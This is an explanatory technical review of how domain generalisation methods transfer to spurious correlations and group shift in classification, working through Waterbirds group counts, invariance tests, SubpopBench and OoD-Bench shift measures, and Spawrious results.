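# Domain generalisation methods applied to spurious correlations and group shift in classification

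## What is group shift, and how can groups be treated as domains?

Group shift, also called subpopulation shift, is a change in the proportions of different kinds of example between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on. High average accuracy can hide a classifier's failure on a small part of the data until that part grows. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical case in which neural networks for recognising pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

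Domain generalisation is the study of how to train a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source absent from training. Each source, such as a hospital or a camera, is called a domain (many papers say "environment"). Many methods compare the training domains and try to keep the patterns that hold in all of them.

Researchers have applied many of these methods to group shift by treating groups as domains. For example, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) presents a class of domain generalisation algorithms and applies them to features from trained networks, on image and text datasets built to study group shift. Researchers have also used group-shift methods for domain generalisation. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) uses Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, as a baseline, treating environments as groups.

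### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a small image dataset that shows the problem clearly. They took photographs labelled by bird species, cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a new background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land.

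The bird is the core feature here because it determines the label and keeps its relation to the label when the data change. The background is a spurious attribute, a property that is correlated with the label in training but does not determine it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* with cars, where the car's body is a robust cue for the class "car" and a highway behind it is a spurious one.

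A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
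| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) calls landbirds over water and waterbirds over land the minority groups, and the other two the majority groups. The share of waterbirds is nearly the same in training and test (23.2% and 22.2%), but only 5% of waterbirds are over land in training, compared with half in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds on purpose, because a test set with the training proportions would have had too few waterbirds over land for a reliable estimate. They also warn that the validation set is balanced only because they built the dataset that way. In most applications, the validation data would be a random sample of the skewed training data, and choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be noisier.

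### Why a high average hides the failure

A classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land. This background rule correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. But it misclassifies every waterbird over land and every landbird over water, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

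Ordinary training, usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to discourage this rule. It picks the model parameters with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. This average weights each of the four groups' losses by the group's share of the training data: 73.0% for landbirds over land, 22.0% for waterbirds over water, 3.8% for landbirds over water and 1.2% for waterbirds over land. If a model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds over land instead got them all right, average accuracy would rise by 1.2 points, but a 1.6-point drop in accuracy on landbirds over land would cancel that gain.

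The counts also imply that waterbirds over land should be misclassified more often than landbirds over water. Suppose a model combines imperfect evidence from the bird itself, such as the shape of the beak, with the background so as to be right as often as possible. Over land the training set has 62 landbirds for each waterbird, so the model should answer 'waterbird' only when the evidence from the bird favours it by more than 62 to 1. Over water there are 5.7 waterbirds for each landbird, so the evidence for 'landbird' only has to exceed 5.7 to 1. Waterbirds over land therefore need evidence about eleven times as strong to be classified correctly.

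Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the general form of this calculation. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a label given an image is a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

$x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the core features and $a$ for the attribute. The first factor stays the same between training and use. The attribute factor and the class factor can both change, and in Waterbirds together they produce the ratios of 62 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. In the test set there are 3.5 landbirds per waterbird on both backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the label and the best classifier would ignore it.

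Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from pretrained weights. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. They computed the average by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so 97.3% should be compared with the background rule's 95.0% under the same weighting, although the rule would score 50% on the raw test set. The network learned something about birds, since the pure background rule would have scored zero on the worst group. In a later run with a wider search over settings, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, with a binomial standard deviation of 1.9 points. That deviation fits a group of 642 test images rather than 2,255, which suggests that the worst group was waterbirds over land, as expected from the group counts.

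The network's perfect training accuracy complicates the account of ERM as a trade between large and small groups. It classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds over land. But the way it fitted those 56 images did not carry over to new ones, so a low training loss on a group does not guarantee good performance on that group at test time.

### Two kinds of shift in one notation

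Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, put domain generalisation and group shift into a common form. They treat all the data as a mixture of domains. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels, and the training and test distributions differ only in how much of each domain they contain:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

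In domain generalisation, no test domain occurs in training. For example, a model might train on tissue slides from some hospitals and be tested on slides from another. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the weights $q_d$ change, and the usual aim is a low error on the worst test domain. Koh and colleagues give the example of a toxic comment filter that should work for comments mentioning any demographic group, including groups rarely mentioned in the training data.

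Domain generalisation and group shift are hard for different reasons. Domain generalisation requires extrapolation, which is possible only under some assumption. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) states the usual one, that training and test domains come from the same underlying distribution over domains, so the differences among training domains indicate how the test domain will differ. Group shift needs no such assumption, because every kind of test example is already present in training. It is hard because some kinds are scarce. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can blur when a test domain appears in training at a very low frequency, and waterbirds over land, at 1.2% of the training set, are close to that case.

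The two problems call for the same remedy. Piratla divides an input into features whose relation to the label is stable across domains and domain-specific features whose correlation with the label is incidental. A classifier that used only the stable features would do well both on a new hospital and on waterbirds over land. Domain generalisation methods might therefore transfer to group shift, since a procedure that can find stable features by comparing hospitals might also find them by comparing groups.

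### The worst mixture is always a single group

Group shift leaves open which proportions will turn up in use. Sagawa and colleagues deal with this by asking for the model that does best under the least favourable proportions. Write $R_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$$

where $q$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. ERM is the special case in which $q$ stays fixed at the training proportions.

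The inner maximum looks like a search over infinitely many mixtures, but it reduces to a comparison of four numbers. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_h R_h(\theta) \;=\; \max_h R_h(\theta)$$

The inequality becomes an equality when all the weight is on the worst group. A model's accuracy on any mixture of groups is at least as high as its accuracy on its worst group, which is why worst-group accuracy became the standard score in this field. The background rule has an error of 5% under the training proportions, 50% under the test proportions and 100% under the worst mixture, which could be all waterbirds over land.

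This protection covers new proportions of the same four groups, but not new combinations such as a waterbird over a desert. Other work on robust optimisation guards against every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues preferred mixtures of groups because this broader family includes implausible distributions, and a model optimised against those can become overly pessimistic. Their approach requires somebody to name the spurious attribute in advance and record its value for each training image.

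### One domain per background

To apply a domain generalisation method to Waterbirds, a researcher has to choose what the domains are, because the definition of a domain leaves this open. Piratla points out that for chest X-rays a domain could be patients of one age or sex, or hospitals with one type of scanner, depending on the application. Waterbirds can be divided into domains in three ways, which suit different methods.

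The most literal approach is to make each value of the spurious attribute a domain. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) does this in its version of DANN, which trains a network against an adversary. The adversary learns to predict the attribute from the network's features, while the network learns features that prevent this. With this approach, Waterbirds has a land domain of 3,554 images and a water domain of 1,241.

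Both domains contain both labels, but in very different proportions. Waterbirds make up 56 of the 3,554 images over land (1.6%) and 1,057 of the 1,241 over water (85.2%). This difference is a problem for methods that match features across domains, such as CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. A feature that identifies the bird type perfectly, equal to 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, has a mean of 0.016 in the land domain and 0.852 in the water domain, so the penalty pushes the network to weaken the feature it needs. The adversary in DANN has the same effect, because features that identify the bird type also help predict the background.

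Methods that look for an invariant predictor have a different problem: when the domains are the two backgrounds, the background itself passes the test for invariance. An invariant predictor is a classifier on learned features that is optimal in every training domain at once, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known method for finding one. From the background alone, the best prediction is a 1.6% probability of a waterbird over land and 85.2% over water. A single classifier can give both predictions because no background occurs in both domains. However, an imperfect bird feature fails the test. If a detector is right nine times in ten for either kind of bird, a positive reading means a waterbird with probability 13% over land and 98% over water, and no classifier that uses only the detector's reading can give both figures.

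*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) derives a general condition, called falsity exposure, which this division violates. The relation between the spurious feature and the label must vary across domains, or an invariant predictor may still depend on that feature. The paper gives label balance as another necessary condition, and the two domains, with shares of 1.6% and 85.2%, are far from balanced.

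Defining domains by background also weakens any method that relies on the loss in each domain. The background rule has an error of 1.6% in the land domain, where it gets 56 examples wrong and 3,498 right, and 14.8% in the water domain. A method that gives more weight to the domain with the higher loss would therefore improve accuracy on landbirds over water but not on the smallest group, waterbirds over land.

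This division does suit methods that work within each class, such as matching features class by class or mixing images of the same class from different domains. Plain matching also becomes reasonable if a researcher first reweights the images so that waterbirds have the same share in both domains. The bird detector then has the same mean over land as over water, and only the background still differs. But the reweighting already breaks the correlation between background and label, so attributing any gain to matching requires a control that uses reweighting alone.

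### One domain per group

Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into one group for each pair of label and attribute values. Treating each group as a domain gives Waterbirds four domains, whose sizes are in the table above.

When each group is a domain, the background rule has 0% error on the two majority groups and 100% error on the two minority groups, so a method that uses each domain's loss concentrates training on the groups where the rule fails. Group DRO is one such method. A simpler one weights each example by the inverse of its group's size, so that one waterbird over land counts as much as 62 landbirds over land.

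The same division is nearly useless for invariant predictors. Every image in a domain has the same label, so the best classifier there is a constant that always predicts "waterbird" in two of the domains and "landbird" in the other two. Requiring one classifier to be optimal in all four domains therefore means requiring it to label every image correctly. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM met that requirement on the training set, with 100% accuracy in each group, but scored 60.0% on the worst group at test time. The condition measures how well the classifier fits the data and gives almost no information about whether it uses the bird or the background.

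Matching features across all four domains would harm classification, because the final classifier would receive similar features for waterbirds and landbirds. A researcher can instead match only pairs of domains with the same label, which is the within-class comparison described above. Even then, one domain in the pair has only 56 images. That is enough to estimate a rough mean, but a covariance matrix estimated from 56 images cannot have full rank with 56 or more features, and deep networks usually have many more.

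Dividing the data either this way or by background requires the attribute's value for every training image. Yang and colleagues note that IRM, CORAL and a related matching method, MMD, require such annotations during training in their benchmark. Separate methods exist for inferring the domains when these annotations are missing.

### Samples with different correlation strengths

In the remaining option, each domain is a sample that contains all four groups, and the correlation between background and label varies in strength across samples. This option is the closest to the setting that invariant methods were designed for.

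Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, rearranged Waterbirds this way for two classification tasks. The correlation coefficients between background and label in the two training environments were 0.36 and 0.63 for the first task, and 0.39 and 0.64 for the second. In the test environment the correlation was zero. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) does the same with photographs of faces, where smiling is the label and hair colour is the spurious attribute.

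The standard training set, with a coefficient of 0.87, allows a worked example. Suppose a researcher deals the 4,795 images into two samples like this:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 2,890 | 608 |
| Landbird over water | 32 | 152 |
| Waterbird over land | 10 | 46 |
| Waterbird over water | 873 | 184 |
| Waterbirds among all images | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Waterbirds among images over water | 96.5% | 54.8% |
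| Waterbirds among images over land | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| Correlation of background and label | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Now the background fails the test for invariance. Over water, the best prediction from the background alone is a 96.5% probability of a waterbird in sample A and 54.8% in sample B, and no single classifier can output both probabilities for the same background. The 90% accurate bird detector passes because waterbirds make up the same share of both samples, so a positive reading means a 73% probability of a waterbird in each. Dividing the same images by background gave the opposite result for both features under the same definition of invariance.

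The test works only if the classifier outputs probabilities. If it output only a class label, predicting waterbird over water and landbird over land would be the best use of the background in both samples, so the background would pass the test again. Invariant methods therefore depend on a loss that rewards accurate confidence, such as the usual logarithmic loss, and they have little information to use once a network has fitted its training data with near-total confidence.

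Methods that penalise differences in loss between domains can also penalise the background rule here, since its error is 1.1% in sample A and 20.0% in sample B. Methods that rely only on loss do better with one domain per group, because mixing groups within a sample makes the differences in loss smaller. With one domain per group, the same rule has an error of 100% in two of the four domains.

The rearrangement also creates no new data. There are still only 56 waterbirds over land, and the contrast between 0.3% and 7.0% rests on 10 of them in one sample and 46 in the other. The researcher had to know every background to divide the images, and could have used that knowledge to work with the four groups directly. The approach is more practical when the samples already exist. Bao and colleagues describe environments defined by the circumstances of data collection, such as location and time,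 which are often recorded when the spurious attribute is not. Nobody then has to annotate backgrounds, or even know that backgrounds are the problem. Instead, the methods assume that the spurious correlation differs between places or periods while the relation between core features and label stays the same, so comparing two hospitals with the same spurious correlation will not reveal it.

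## Which benchmarks test the transfer, and what shift does each contain?

Researchers test domain generalisation methods on group shift using a few public datasets, most of which were built for other purposes. The kind of shift in each dataset depends on which label, attribute and train-test split a study uses, so two studies can run different tests on the same dataset.

### Drawing styles, cameras and hospitals

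The classic domain generalisation test sets have no labelled spurious attribute. PACS has 9,991 images of objects and creatures in seven classes, and its four domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual test, which trains a model on three domains, tests it on the fourth, repeats this with each domain held out in turn, and reports the mean accuracy. Office-Home follows the same plan with 15,588 images in 65 classes. Terra Incognita has 24,788 photographs of wild animals, and its four domains are camera-trap locations.

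Spurious features can matter in these datasets too. Camelyon17 contains 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. As *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains, three hospitals supply the training images and a fourth supplies the test images, so slide-staining artefacts that help a classifier in training may mislead it at the test hospital. Nobody has labelled these artefacts, so researchers cannot compute accuracy for the groups that the artefacts define.

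Camelyon17 is one of the ten datasets in WILDS. Koh and colleagues class five as domain generalisation, one, CivilComments, as pure subpopulation shift, and four as hybrids of the two. FMoW, a hybrid, has 523,846 satellite images labelled by land use. Its test images come from later years than its training images, but both sets cover the same world regions, and the aim is high accuracy in every region.

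### Datasets with labelled groups

SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues assembled, has 12 datasets, including Waterbirds. The table gives the sizes of eight others.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Eight identities | 148,304 | 31,282 (21.1%) | 1,003 (0.7%) |
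| MultiNLI | Three relations between sentences | Negation | 206,175 | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 789 (34.7%) | 196 (8.6%) |
| NICO++ | 60 classes | Six contexts | 62,657 | 811 (1.3%) | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any finding or none | Race and gender | 303,591 | 68,575 (22.6%) | 7,846 (2.6%) |
| CheXpert | Any finding or none | Race and gender | 167,093 | 51,606 (30.9%) | 506 (0.3%) |
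| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 338,134 | 299,089 (88.5%) | 574 (0.2%) |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and its smallest group is blond men. The group sizes and class proportions in SubpopBench imply that about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, although *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes most women in the set as blonde. The best guess from gender alone is therefore "not blond" for both men and women, whereas in Waterbirds the best guess from the background alone changes with the background. Gender still distorts predictions when hair colour is unclear. There are about 48 non-blond men for each blond man and about 3 non-blond women for each blond woman, so a classifier that maximises overall accuracy needs roughly fifteen times more evidence to call a man blond than to call a woman blonde.

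The full WILDS version of CivilComments has 448,000 online comments. The attribute is a mention of one of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), which makes 16 groups when combined with the two labels. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, these can overlap, since one comment may mention both Black and LGBTQ people. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) follows earlier work in using a coarse version, where the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. This version has four groups, and their worst-group accuracy can hide a failure on comments about one religion.

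In MultiNLI, the classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation is common in the contradictory pairs, so a model may learn to predict contradiction from a word such as "no". Only about 7% of the training examples contain a negation.

MetaShift exists in at least two forms. In SubpopBench, cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors, but both animals appear in both settings. *HSFM* (2026) instead trains on 611 cats on sofas or beds and 512 dogs on benches or bikes, then tests on 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelf backgrounds. Each training context therefore appears with only one animal, and the shelf context is new at test time.

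NICO++ began as a domain generalisation benchmark. Yang and colleagues' version has 60 classes and six contexts (autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water), which gives 360 groups. They used groups with fewer than 75 images only for validation and testing, not for training. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses only foxes and wolves, trains on four of the contexts, and tests on autumn and dim. The study of coreset selection uses a third version, rearranged to contain a spurious correlation.

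The chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR come from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and those in CheXpert come from Stanford. For both datasets, Yang and colleagues define 12 groups by combining three race categories, two gender categories and the two labels. CXRMultisite mixes the two datasets so that 90% of patients with pneumonia come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of healthy patients come from CheXpert. Its smallest group is therefore pneumonia cases from CheXpert.

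Yang and colleagues split all three X-ray datasets at random into training, validation and test data, so the groups have about the same proportions in each part. The shift comes only from using worst-group accuracy as the score.

### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues derive four basic kinds of shift from the attribute and class factors in the earlier factorisation of $P(y \mid x)$. One dataset can contain several of these shifts.

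The first kind is spurious correlation. In training, an attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall, and in the test data this is no longer so:

$$P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}}), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = P_{\text{test}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$$

Waterbirds shows the effect when a classifier sees only the background, so that the core factor is 1. In the training set, 95.0% of waterbirds are over water, compared with 25.9% of all images, so the attribute factor for "waterbird" over water is 0.950/0.259 = 3.67. Multiplying this by the class factor of 0.232 gives an 85.2% probability that a bird over water is a waterbird. Over land, the attribute factor is 0.068 and the probability is 1.6%. In the test set, the attribute factor is 1 on both backgrounds.

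Class imbalance acts through the class prior, $P_{\text{train}}(y)$. If $P_{\text{train}}(y) \gg P_{\text{train}}(y')$ and the classes are equally common at test time, the model favours $y$ too strongly. In CXRMultisite, fewer than 2% of the training images show pneumonia, which biases almost every prediction towards "healthy".

Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are rare in training but not at test time: $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P_{\text{train}}(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$. Yang and colleagues infer that the model will be less confident on inputs with the rare value $a'$. This does not follow when the attribute is unrelated to the label. Suppose one type of scanner produced 90% of sick patients' X-rays and 90% of healthy patients' X-rays. The attribute factor would then be 1 for every scanner (0.9/0.9 for the common type and 0.1/0.1 for the others).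 Rare attribute values can still cause errors because the model has few examples from which to learn what disease looks like on the other scanners, but Bayes' theorem does not describe this effect of limited data.

Attribute generalisation is the extreme case, in which $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some attribute value that occurs at test time. This probability is conditional on the label, so the value only has to be missing from one class. NICO++ meets the condition because some classes lack some contexts, even though all six contexts appear in training. Two other SubpopBench datasets also test attribute generalisation, although they have no attribute labels. In ImageNetBG, the training images are ordinary photographs in nine classes, and the test images show objects with swapped backgrounds. In Living17, the training and test images come from different subclasses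 of the same 17 kinds of living thing.

The factorisation requires a loose reading of "core features". If $x_{\text{core}}$ determined the label, knowing the label would add no information beyond it, and the attribute factor would always be 1. The scheme describes a classifier that has only partial evidence about the object, so the background can change its decision.

### How much the attribute reveals about the label

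To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

$$\text{NMI}(A;Y) = \frac{2\, I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. $I(A;Y)$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The NMI is 0 when the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. In the Waterbirds training set, the label has an entropy of 0.78 bits and the background 0.82. Knowing the background reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.54 bits, so the NMI is 0.67. In CelebA, knowing the person's gender removes only 0.08 of the label's 0.61 bits of entropy.

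| Dataset | NMI | Kinds of shift listed in SubpopBench |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | Spurious correlation |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | 0.11 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | Attribute imbalance |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalisation |
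| CivilComments | 0.02 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.01 | Attribute imbalance |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |

In Waterbirds, the attribute carries five times as much information about the label as in any other dataset. Success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on datasets where the attribute carries a few hundredths as much.

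An attribute with a low NMI can still be harmful. NMI is an average over all examples, so negation in MultiNLI scores low partly because 93% of the examples have none, however strongly it predicts contradiction in the rest. In CXRMultisite, about 13% of the images from MIMIC-CXR show pneumonia, compared with 0.2% of those from CheXpert, but pneumonia is so rare that knowing the hospital removes little uncertainty overall. Yang and colleagues add that NMI does not measure how easily a network can recognise the attribute, which matters because a model cannot exploit a correlation with something it fails to detect.

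### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues use a scheme with two kinds of shift that also covers datasets without group labels. Let $z$ be a value of the features that do not determine the label, such as a background or a drawing style. Let $p$ be the probability function of the training data and $q$ that of the test data. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the values that occur in both. Then

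$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\, dz$$

Diversity shift adds up the probability of features that one dataset has and the other lacks. In correlation shift, the sum over $y$ measures how much the label probabilities for a given feature differ between training and test. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. The factor of one half keeps both quantities between 0 and 1. The definitions assume that each label has the same frequency in training and test, which can be achieved by reweighting.

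For Waterbirds, if $z$ is the background and the images are reweighted so that both labels are equally common, half of the images are over water in both training and test. The square-root term is therefore 0.5 for each background. Waterbirds make up 95% of the images over water in training and 50% in test, so the share of each label changes by 0.45. The changes over land are the same size. Correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45, and diversity shift is 0 because no background is new.

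The shelf version of MetaShift gives the opposite result, with a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0, because no context occurs in both training and test. Each training context still predicts the animal perfectly. Correlation shift measures how much a shortcut's relation to the label changes among features found in both training and test data, not how well the shortcut predicts the label in training.

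For most datasets nobody has listed the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find them. Given an image and its label, the network predicts whether the pair came from the training or the test data. The label is necessary because a feature can be equally common in both sets and still have a different relation to the label. In the reweighted Waterbirds example, land backgrounds are equally common in both sets, but waterbirds over land are ten times as common in the test data.

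The network compresses each image to eight numbers. Ye and colleagues estimate the density of these numbers in the training and test data by placing a small bell curve on each data point and adding the curves. Regions where either density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift. Ye and colleagues approximate the integral for each shift by random sampling.

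| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (rearranged) | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO (rearranged) | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |

Most of the datasets contain mainly correlation shift or mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, has a correlation shift of 0.55 and no diversity shift. The classic domain generalisation sets and the spurious correlation sets therefore test nearly separate abilities, and good results on PACS are weak evidence that a method will improve accuracy on blond men in CelebA.

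The sizes of the estimates are less reliable than this division. The value for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a very large error. The estimates for the two rearranged datasets can also be checked against their known group counts. In the CelebA version, each of two training environments has 12,133 blond and 12,133 non-blond people, with 462 blond men in one and 924 in the other, and the four test groups are equal in size. Applying the formula directly to gender gives a correlation shift of 0.44. NICO, an earlier dataset related to NICO++, has animals mostly in forests and on grass during training and vehicles mostly on snow and beaches, while the test set reverses this nine to one. Applying the formula to its context labels gives 0.86. The network's estimates are lower in both cases and rank the two datasets in the wrong order, probably because contexts in real photographs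 are hard to recognise.

### Spawrious

Most spurious correlation datasets test on attribute–label combinations that also appear in training. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built an image benchmark that combines a spurious correlation with test domains absent from training. It has 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, from prompts that varied the dog's fur and pose, the location and the time of day. They then used a second model to caption each image and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

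The benchmark has two settings, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the one-to-one setting, each breed has its own background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of every breed share one neutral background. At test time, each breed appears only on a background assigned to another breed in training. In the many-to-many setting, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two others, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test time.

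| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow, some beach | Desert | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert, some beach | Jungle | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |

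Every test background also occurs in training, so only the combination of breed and background is new. SubpopBench's scheme would class this as both attribute generalisation and spurious correlation. The OoD-Bench formulas, applied to the backgrounds, give almost pure correlation shift. It is 0.96 in the one-to-one setting, where diversity shift is 0.04, and 1 in the many-to-many setting.

The test for invariance cannot detect the change from 97% to 87% that Lynch and colleagues intended as a signal that the background is spurious. In both training environments of the hard one-to-one version, every dog in a jungle is a bulldog, and the dogs on beaches are divided equally among the four breeds. The best prediction from the background is therefore the same in both environments, and the background passes as an invariant predictor. Its error rate does differ, at about 2% and 10%, so methods that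 compare losses could use this difference. In the many-to-many setting, pairs of breeds are perfectly linked to pairs of backgrounds in both environments, so comparing the environments cannot reveal that the link is spurious.

Lynch and colleagues compared ERM with Group DRO, IRM and three methods that penalise differences between feature distributions (CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE). The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the smaller ResNet-18 and the others are for ResNet-50.

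| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard | Mean | Mean, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
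| CausIRL | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

All methods reached 98–99% on new images of the breed and background combinations seen in training, so even the best lost about 20 points on average when the combinations changed. A classifier that used only the background would score zero on the changed combinations, so every model learned a good deal about the dogs. The errors still followed the backgrounds, however. For example, in the hard one-to-one version, ERM mistook bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds, the breed it had seen on mountains.

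CORAL and CausIRL beat ERM by about seven points with both networks, which is the clearest gain in the table. MMD-AAE was the best method with ResNet-18 but only equalled ERM with ResNet-50. ERM, Group DRO and IRM differ by about two points with ResNet-50, which may be noise, since the spread across runs appears to range from one to nine points. A vision transformer trained with ERM scored 59.4%, lower than either ResNet trained the same way.

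Lynch and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels according to how well ERM did, and they offer no theory of why one arrangement is harder than another. With ResNet-50, three of the six methods did worse on the medium many-to-many version than on the hard one. All the spurious attributes are backgrounds, so the benchmark does not cover cues that are part of the object.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

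Newer benchmarks mostly rearrange existing data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies different shifts at once to datasets with several labelled attributes. In its version of CelebA, the label is gender and the attributes are hair colour, smiling and hair style. One attribute can be correlated with the label while another has values missing from training and a third has rare values. The paper uses 33 such arrangements of each of five datasets and adds three real-world datasets, including Camelyon17 and FMoW, for a total of 168 pairs of training and test data.

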